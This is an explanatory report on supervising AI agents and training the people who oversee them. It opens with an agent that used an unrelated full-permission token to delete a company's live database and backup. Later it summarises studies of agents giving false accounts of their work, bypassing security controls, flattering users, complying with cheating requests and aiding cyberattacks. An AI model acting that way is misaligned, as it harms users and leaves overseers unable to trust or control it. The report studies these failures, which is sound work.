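Jeremy Crane, an experienced developer, founded PocketOS, which runs a software platform for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, he was using a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, describes what happened next, based on Crane's public post and an interview with him.

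The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token allowed every kind of operation, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the staging copy and the live system, and the agent's command deleted the live database along with its backup.

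The rental companies lost reservations and new customer sign-ups, and Crane was still restoring service 30 hours later. He had been at his computer during the deletion, but it took only nine seconds. He realised something was wrong when he started getting texts because systems were going down.

Crane was partly responsible, because a token with full permissions was in a file the agent could open. He had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but a language model treats such rules as text to take into account and can fail to follow them. A token without permission to delete anything would have protected the database whatever the agent tried to do. Security specialists use the term "least privilege" for giving an agent only the access its current task needs.

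The credential mismatch was a good reason for the agent to stop and ask. Instead, it took a credential that nobody had given it for this purpose and used it for an irreversible action without making sure which system the action would affect.

According to Crane, Railway didn't ask for confirmation or limit the token to one environment. A confirmation step would have helped only if a person had to complete it, because an agent that can send a delete command can usually also send a "yes". Keeping the backup where the same command couldn't reach it would have made the deletion much less damaging, though it wouldn't have prevented it.

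Crane says his setup was exactly what the vendors tell developers to use. That may well be true, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if it isn't, he was no novice, and greater general skill with computers would probably have made little difference, since an expert can know that tokens are dangerous and still forget one in an old file. Closer attention wouldn't have helped either, because hardly anyone can read a command, understand it and stop it within nine seconds.

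In larger organisations, agents may also go unwatched because everyone thinks supervision is someone else's job. Aquino gives an example from James Cook, a consultant at IBM, in which an employee asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates the employee's entitlement, suggests a plan and files the request. If the calculation is wrong, responsibility could lie with the personnel department, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever owns the leave process. Each may assume another checks the figures. Calling an agent an employee may make this worse. Aquino cites research in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

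### The failures that users report

Stories like Crane's spread because they are dramatic. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong more generally, using 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers searched them for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. A language model sorted the posts, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

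The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups:

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | Processing 50 items one by one with a language model when a simple lookup would do |
| Ignoring instructions or departing from the plan | 26.8% | Doing something else after the user has approved a plan |
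| Giving a false account of its work, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | Reporting that it updated 15 files when it updated 14 |
| Overstepping its authority, or asking when it needn't | 15.7% | Rewriting a text it was only supposed to give advice on |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar behaviour | 6.8% | Giving wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing the names and reservation times of customers |
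| Meeting a target without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | Marking support requests as resolved before the customer has confirmed it |

Crane's agent would belong mainly in the fourth row, which includes acting outside the task (7.5% of all failures), taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%) and bypassing security controls (1.3%).

These percentages are shares of complaints and can't show how often agents fail, because people post only about what they notice and what annoys or alarms them. The communities were mostly for programmers, and the model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures that the researchers found by hand. The categories also cover only what the agent did, and leave out how many users had given it more access than it needed, so they are better evidence about agents' behavior than about users' carelessness.

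In a second study, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 people who often use agents to read short scenarios and say whether the same thing had happened to them. Of the 17 asked about agents that give in to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. Participants rated these two failures the most serious, at 4.2 and 4.1 on a five-point scale. In general, the more serious a failure seemed, the harder people thought it would be to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories).

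Some participants may have had a security failure without noticing, so the true numbers could be higher. Either way, people learn mostly about failures that are easy to see and do little damage from day-to-day use. A person can work with an agent for a year and learn not to take its flattery seriously, but still know very little about the failures that could ruin their business.

Experience also seems to make people less worried. Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have been right, because they had seen how much damage it does and how to repair it. But the study included only people who still used agents frequently, so it might have missed people who stopped using them after a serious failure, such as losing a company database.

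People who had only imagined a failure were also more likely to suggest restricting what the agent may do, while those who had experienced one more often suggested rewriting the instructions or checking more of the work by hand. This may be partly because the failures they had experienced were mostly milder, and better instructions are often enough to fix those. Users who described an agent overstepping its authority, however, tended to restrict its permissions. Such a restriction would have prevented a failure like the one at PocketOS, where Crane's safety rules were only instructions and did not stop the agent.

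### Dishonesty at one remove

Crane didn't want his database deleted, but in other cases an agent's wrongdoing benefits its user. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. The hypothesis was that lying is morally uncomfortable because most people don't like to see themselves as liars, and that someone who can get a machine to lie without telling it to might avoid that discomfort.

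They used a well-known test of honesty. A participant rolls a die ten times in private, where no one can check the results, and earns as many cents for each roll as the number they report. An honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60 cents. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this test predicts more serious dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

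In the first experiment, 597 people each took part in one of four versions. One group reported their die rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine do it. The first of these three gave the machine exact rules, such as which number to report after rolling a 1. The second chose whether to train it on data from an honest player, one who sometimes cheated, or one who always reported a 6. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

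| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose the training data | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people produced almost the same figures, although participants could now choose whether to delegate.

Writing a rule to report a 6 after rolling a 1 means spelling out a lie, while turning a dial toward profit only states a goal. That difference fits the idea that people feel moral discomfort about lying. It doesn't explain why honesty was 20 percentage points lower when people wrote explicit rules for a machine than when they reported the rolls themselves, a result Köbis and colleagues hadn't predicted. Perhaps some people find it easier to lie once in a rule than ten times in person.

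Participants might also have taken a dial labelled "maximize profit" as a hint that profit was the point of the exercise. The result held when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the new labels also mention profit. Ignorance of what the machine would do doesn't explain much of the cheating, at least for the training data. The researchers asked a separate group how a machine would behave after training on each set, and the most common answer was correct for every set.

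About half of the participants handed over the task whichever interface they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the interface was vague. This suggests that people weren't looking for a way to shift responsibility onto a machine. More of them cheated, though, when they had the dial.

### Requests to cheat, and who carries them out

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human and for a machine. The writers classed 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating. Other people who read the instructions classed 40% that way, mainly because they saw more requests for occasional cheating. The writers may have understated what they had asked for, or the readers may have been too suspicious. The study found no sign that people asked machines to cheat more than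 they asked humans to.

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed honest instructions. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the institute that led the research, gives the figures for instructions to cheat as much as possible, in this task and in a similar one about tax:

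| | Humans who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

People described about 15 in every 100 of their own die-roll instructions as requests for full cheating. Human agents would carry out about 6 of those 15, and GPT-4 about 14. If people switched from human agents to GPT-4, this kind of cheating would therefore more than double without anybody becoming less honest, because the human agents who refused would no longer be involved. GPT-4 also complied with instructions written for humans, so its compliance didn't depend on how people address machines.

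In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of what they declared, so cheating took money from a charity that most participants supported. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. That difference is small for one taxpayer but would add up to a large sum for a tax authority.

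Köbis and colleagues also gave the die-roll instructions to three other models. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced compliance somewhat. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. This remedy is awkward because somebody has to write a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

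All four models are old by now, and compliance rates may be very different in current ones. The newer models in the study responded less well to the reminders than GPT-4, the oldest. In Pan and colleagues' negotiation experiments, much newer models still misled the other side without being asked to. But those experiments didn't include requests to cheat, and a model that bluffs unprompted might still refuse an open request. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date, because the versions with rules, training data and a dial didn't involve a language model.

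It is harder to tell which of the honesty rates applies to agents in practice. 25% of the written instructions were dishonest, close to the figure for explicit rules, which suggests that people are much less tempted to cheat when they use ordinary language than when they use the dial. However, instructions about a die roll leave little room for vagueness, because the writer has to mention the numbers somehow. Many requests to agents are more like the dial. The woman who told her agent to get the best possible price for her car, for example, set a goal and left the means open, including whether to invent a rival buyer.

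Some businesses have ended up in a similar position. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software suggested rents to landlords, for alleged price-fixing. RealPage had promised in its marketing that the software would take every opportunity to raise prices. A ride-hailing company's algorithm moved drivers around to create an artificial shortage and trigger higher fares. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development considers it likely that no one told such systems to cheat, and that they were following loosely defined profit goals.

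People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing an agent with a record of it. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants what each agent had reported in the past and let them choose between agents. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest one if it was a machine. However, 74% of the participants in both the written die-roll study and the tax study said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time. This preference was strongest among honest participants, so giving people that option may have the least effect on those most likely to cheat.

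### Attackers who need less skill

Breaking into a computer system used to take several kinds of expertise, and a criminal who lacked one of them got stuck or had to find a partner. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes how attackers without such knowledge, known as "script kiddies", began to cause trouble when experts' ready-made tools became widespread. Unlike those tools, an AI agent can decide what to do next when something doesn't work.

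On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attacks with AI agents had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change.

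Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual report had predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote at the time that software companies were finding many more weaknesses with AI's help, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The two statements are compatible if the attacks since September exploited old weaknesses that system owners had never fixed.

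The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attacks now take less effort. It is weaker evidence that the attackers lack skill, because a skilled criminal who can run 50 attacks at once would also cause a marked rise in attacks. The agency noted that the tools give attackers no abilities that the typical criminal couldn't already get. But criminals who could get a tool may not have known how to use it, and the agent may be supplying that knowledge.

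Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, 560 of them (67%) had used AI to write malware. Attackers increasingly used AI in the later, more complex stages of an attack, where many would previously have been stopped by a lack of technical knowledge. BeInCrypto's *AI Is Handing Hackers Tools That Once Belonged to Elite Attackers* reports that the share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within the year.

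Such a rise could have other causes. Anthropic may have become better at spotting serious cases. It also selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them, and an elaborate attack probably leaves more detail than a clumsy one. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. If so, the data describe the less careful criminals, who are the most relevant to the question of low skill.

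Reports give different weight to attackers' skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, which covers Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, says that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations in that report. Schneier on Security says that most current AI systems can carry out attacks automatically, but that they all "do better in the hands of skilled attackers". An older NCSC assessment, looking ahead to 2027, predicted that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models.

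AI can make novices responsible for a much larger share of successful attacks, even if experts remain far more likely to succeed. Suppose there are 50 novices for every expert and each person attempts one attack. Without AI, a novice succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and an expert once in 10, so novices account for about 5% of successful attacks. With AI, a novice succeeds once in 100 attempts and an expert once in 4. The expert is still 25 times as likely to succeed, but novices now account for two thirds of successful attacks. These figures are invented and the real ones are unknown, but they show why a police force and an intelligence agency could disagree about whether skill still matters after the same change.

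### Whether better supervision would help

Greater ability helps most against careless use, provided it is the right kind. An OpenClaw user who understood the default settings could have changed them, or decided that the program wasn't worth the risk. Crane had plenty of general ability, but he needed a specific habit. Checking which credentials the agent could reach before it started would have saved his database. This habit is easy to teach, but users have to repeat the check for every new project, so it also depends on their willingness. Nor can it make up for a provider that accepts an irreversible command from any program with the right token.

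Whether more skill would reduce dishonesty by delegation depends on what people were thinking when they set the dial. Some may have wanted to do well and never considered how a machine could profit from die rolls. Learning to foresee how an agent will fill in an incomplete instruction would help them. Others may have understood and been glad not to have to ask for cheating outright. More skill would not make them more honest, and might even help them find innocent-sounding instructions. The answers about the training data suggest that understanding wasn't the main problem there. An experiment could separate the two groups by showing people what the machine will report at their chosen setting before they confirm it. Those who had not thought about it should then turn the dial back, although some of the others might too, once they could no longer claim ignorance.

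Skill at supervising AI agents makes attackers more dangerous. Writing about the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concludes that what separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning directing an AI system through the many steps of an operation. The best performers at KPMG directed their agent in a similar way. In the total-harm formula, a malicious user's skill raises exposure and leaves the catch rate at zero, because the user wants the harmful actions.

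This is not a strong reason to stop teaching supervision. Criminals already have a strong incentive to learn orchestration by themselves, and a course on checking an agent's invoices would add little to what they know. Careful users also leave less for attackers to exploit. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The token in Crane's unrelated file was such a key. His own agent found it first, but an intruder's agent could have found it too, so removing such keys protects against both.

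Advanced training in running many agents at once on long technical tasks is a more serious worry, because it would help a capable attacker about as much as a capable engineer. Limiting access to a model's most dangerous capabilities is a better defense against such attackers than changing how they supervise agents, since someone who wants the harm will approve every permission prompt.

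## What training and practice can do

A course for supervisors might cover how agents fail, how to check their work, the subject of that work, and habits such as looking for forgotten access keys before an agent starts. Some of this is much easier to teach than the rest. People can learn in an afternoon that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, but learning enough accounting to notice a wrong figure takes years. Habits help only while people keep them up.

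There appears to be no controlled trial of training people to supervise AI agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The best evidence therefore comes from related problems, such as whether a lesson helps people reject a chatbot's wrong answers or avoid fraudulent emails.

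### Lessons about how AI fails

The easiest kind of training to provide is a short text about AI's mistakes. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen randomly chosen students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then did eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested answer from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the suggestions were wrong.

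| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct suggestions | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Chose rightly whether to accept | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The lower acceptance of wrong suggestions could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, but the increase in rejecting correct suggestions was statistically significant. So the lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general, with no clear sign that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

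Even when the students rejected a wrong suggestion, they usually didn't find the correct answer. Across both groups, they found it in only 22 of 69 cases, which is not much better than guessing among the remaining options. A supervisor who senses that an agent's figure is wrong has the same problem if they don't know the subject well enough to work out the right one.

Just urging people to be sceptical may do harm. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling them to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

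An interactive lesson had a clearer effect, though on a different problem. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers, and then pick which of two answers would earn the higher reward. Some of the examples show how models persuade people, such as by appealing to their emotions.

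The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to either the LLMimic tutorial or a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted with an AI that asked for a donation to a charity, tried to get money out of them by any means, or steered them toward a particular hotel. The odds that the AI succeeded were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the video. An AI that normally persuades half of the people it talks to would therefore persuade 37% of those who had done the tutorial. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

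People resisted the charity as well as the swindler, so part of the effect may be general suspicion, as in Estonia. They also knew that no real money was involved, and they met the AI right after the tutorial. LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings didn't explain who resisted. Resisting a sales pitch is a small part of supervision, though it might help when an agent confidently reports that it has finished a job.

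Much longer courses don't fully protect people from AI's mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions given to some of the doctors, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial shows only that much of the problem remained after 20 hours of training. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

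### Practice with feedback

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour, practice-based workshop with 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. The pupils discussed faulty AI answers, then worked in small groups with prompts of varying quality. For each prompt, they predicted whether it would work, tried it, judged the answer and made improvements. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out something important.

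The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group, but the two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After using an incomplete prompt, pupils in the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and its final scores were modestly higher.

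This looks more like better judgement than the result in Estonia does. The evidence is weaker in one way, because the researchers had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. A test after two days also can't show whether pupils still ask follow-up questions a term later.

The closest thing to a trial of training people to supervise agents is the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people caught more silent defects after seeing the results of their first programs. The experiment had no comparison group that didn't see those results. Participants' confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so there was no sign that they got better at knowing when they had missed a defect.

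The recordings hint at what to practise. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they caught a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read the code or think about unusual cases, but an activity log captures little of either.

Feedback could also help people use an AI's explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies in which people made decisions with AI. It compared each human-AI team with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, the team did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When people got explanations and the right answers, the team did 0.30 better, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

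A plausible reason is that people who see the right answers learn which explanations to believe. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave this kind of feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

Supervisors at work seldom get this kind of feedback. Employers could provide some by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in an agent's output. For example, a firm could add one duplicate invoice a week to the batch an agent prepares, tell the clerk who checks the batch whether they caught it, and make sure nobody pays it. A clerk who starts missing the duplicates may need a break or more training. Planted errors would also make faults more common, which might help people stay attentive.

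Planting errors has drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues raise. An employer could use the results to rate staff, and staff who know this may learn to recognise the planted errors and neglect the rest. If the planted errors are all duplicate invoices, a clerk who looks only for duplicates will catch every one and still miss a payment to the wrong account.

### Security training at a hospital system

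It is hard to tell from a same-day test whether a lesson will become a habit. A better comparison is the training employers have given for years against phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Like a harmful permission request, a phishing email is rare among routine messages, and one careless click can cause harm.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent out ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page with either text or an interactive exercise. Anyone who clicked in the control group saw only an error message.

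Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees also had to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. The wording of the email mattered far more than either. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, and others fooled 30% or more.

Anyone who evaluates a course without a control group can mistake an easier test for learning. If an employer sends a convincing phishing email before the course and a clumsy one afterwards, clicks could fall from 30% to 2% even if nobody learned anything. Likewise, people would seem to have improved at finding faults planted in an agent's work if the second set were easier to spot.

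One reason for the poor result is that employees hardly took part in the training. Only those who clicked saw it, typically about one in ten for each email, although more than half of employees clicked at least once during the trial. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that a third of users closed the training page immediately and 75% spent a minute or less on it. People who finished the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email. The exercise may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises.

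Lack of knowledge may not have been the main problem. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment at another organisation in which trained employees did no better than those who only received an email warning of the consequences of failing again. In that case, the useful part of the training was probably the reminder. Other studies they cite found that gains in security knowledge disappeared within one to five months.

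The comparison with agents is inexact because criminals design phishing emails to deceive, while most harmful requests from an agent are mistakes made during work the user asked for. The trial is also much weaker evidence against a two-hour workshop than against pages that people can close after ten seconds. But short online training is the easiest kind for a large employer to give everyone, and on this evidence it would do little to make people read their permission prompts.

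### Learning through use

People might also learn just by using AI. For its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of this in a week of conversations with Claude from February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points after it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

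People who have used Claude for longer may have learned to ask for what they want. They were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude in several steps, and less likely to hand over the whole job. But Anthropic compared different people at one point in time, and it mentions two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled with technology to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

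The second of these could by itself produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If 60% of the less successful half give up within six months and everyone else stays, the remaining users will average 69%, even though nobody has improved. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week.

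Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so here too an unnoticed fault could count as a success. In the coding experiment, frequent users of agents did no better at catching silent defects, so people may get better at getting useful results without getting better at catching mistakes. Practice probably teaches people most about what they get feedback on, and users can see whether they got an answer more easily than whether it was right.

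### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Using an agent may also erode the skills needed to supervise it, as Bainbridge's irony of automation suggests. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees had noticed this: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". However, people are poor judges of their own skill with AI, and may be no better at judging how fast they are losing other skills.

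The best experiment on this question tested how people learn a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them to find errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people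 spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
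| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Someone who delegates the work and then makes sure they understand it may therefore lose little, and supervisors can do the same with an agent. But the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been keener to learn and might have done well on the quiz regardless of what help they had.

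The trial lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because they don't have to think through each question before they ask it. A longer study of 153 high school students in Taiwan, summarised in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), offers some support. In a six-week programming course, students who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks did worse than those who didn't. The researchers blamed overreliance, but also ChatGPT's errors and unclear explanations, which may be less of a problem with current models.

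Both studies are about people who were still learning. They support the worry that a new employee who only approves drafts will never become an expert, but they don't show that an experienced accountant forgets accounting by delegating it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is a good argument that agents are harder to supervise than search engines, but it is less relevant to whether people's skills will decline.

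*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between language models and calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic does little harm, because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models make more mistakes, and people use them in place of broader skills such as writing and critical reasoning. The argument about reliability will weaken for any task that agents learn to do almost perfectly, but people may still need the broader skills for other tasks.

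Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they argue that a supervisor needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and that no display can make up for an employer who assigns the wrong person or gives the supervisor too much to review.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, won't need supervising. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has shown such AI to be achievable, and that poor supervision could itself make agents worse. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers then train the next model on those approvals, it may learn to write reports that are pleasant to skim instead of ones that reveal problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, without data showing that it has happened. It also depends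 on developers treating approval as proof of good work, and developers could avoid that mistake by independently checking a sample of approved work.

To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their tasks without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping. If an agent triples someone's output, working without it one day in ten reduces their total output by about 7%. That loss seems worth accepting for a firm that would otherwise have nobody left who can check the agent's accounts, but hard to justify for work that nobody will ever need to take over. Nobody appears to have tested how much unaided practice people need to stay able to supervise an agent.

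### Courses in schools and workplaces

Few courses have results as informative as those of the French workshop. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* cites a researcher who found that most school programmes on generative AI are small, short and concentrated in science and technology. The paper itself describes a programme in Greece that taught high school students to deal with AI's false statements. The programme used questionnaires to measure students' attitudes to AI and their anxiety about it, but a student can become less anxious about AI without getting better at catching its mistakes.

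Professional education has begun to include practice with AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors with AI training took part in a trial of diagnosis with and without a language model. Because all of them had the training, the trial can measure the effect of using the model but can't isolate the effect of the training.

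Workplace courses seldom get even that much testing. KPMG wants employers to teach the working style of its best performers, but its results describe how people already worked. Some employers run courses because the law requires them to ensure AI literacy, and they may care more about attendance than results. An employer who can't train everyone at once could find out more at little extra cost by choosing at random who goes first. A few months later, it could plant the same faults in the agents' work for both groups and count how many each group catches.

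## Interfaces, automatic checks and safe defaults

Companies that build agents can also design their products so that supervision takes less skill and attention. Some designs help a person check the agent's work. Others leave most of the checking to software, or limit the damage from harmful actions that nobody catches. Designs that rely less on the person should help most when people are inexperienced, tired or in a hurry, as long as those people leave the protection switched on.

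### Fewer and larger decisions

An agent that presents a plan before it starts can replace dozens of permission prompts with one decision. The business owner with 600 unread messages may not understand a command, but she can see that "archive anything older than ten days" is a bad rule. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests.

However, a plan can't cover what the agent decides later. A plan for the routine task Crane's agent was doing at PocketOS probably wouldn't have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Reviewing plans is therefore a good way to catch misunderstandings of the request, but it gives little protection against steps the agent improvises.

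### Clearer records of what the agent did

People who come back to a finished task need a record they can check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

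In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and it was sometimes wrong. In a food order, it showed three items being added to the cart when only two had been.

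The second study tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, which came with a list of the agent's assumptions (for example, that the family wouldn't bring guests). Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a reasonable process even if the agent carried out a step badly.

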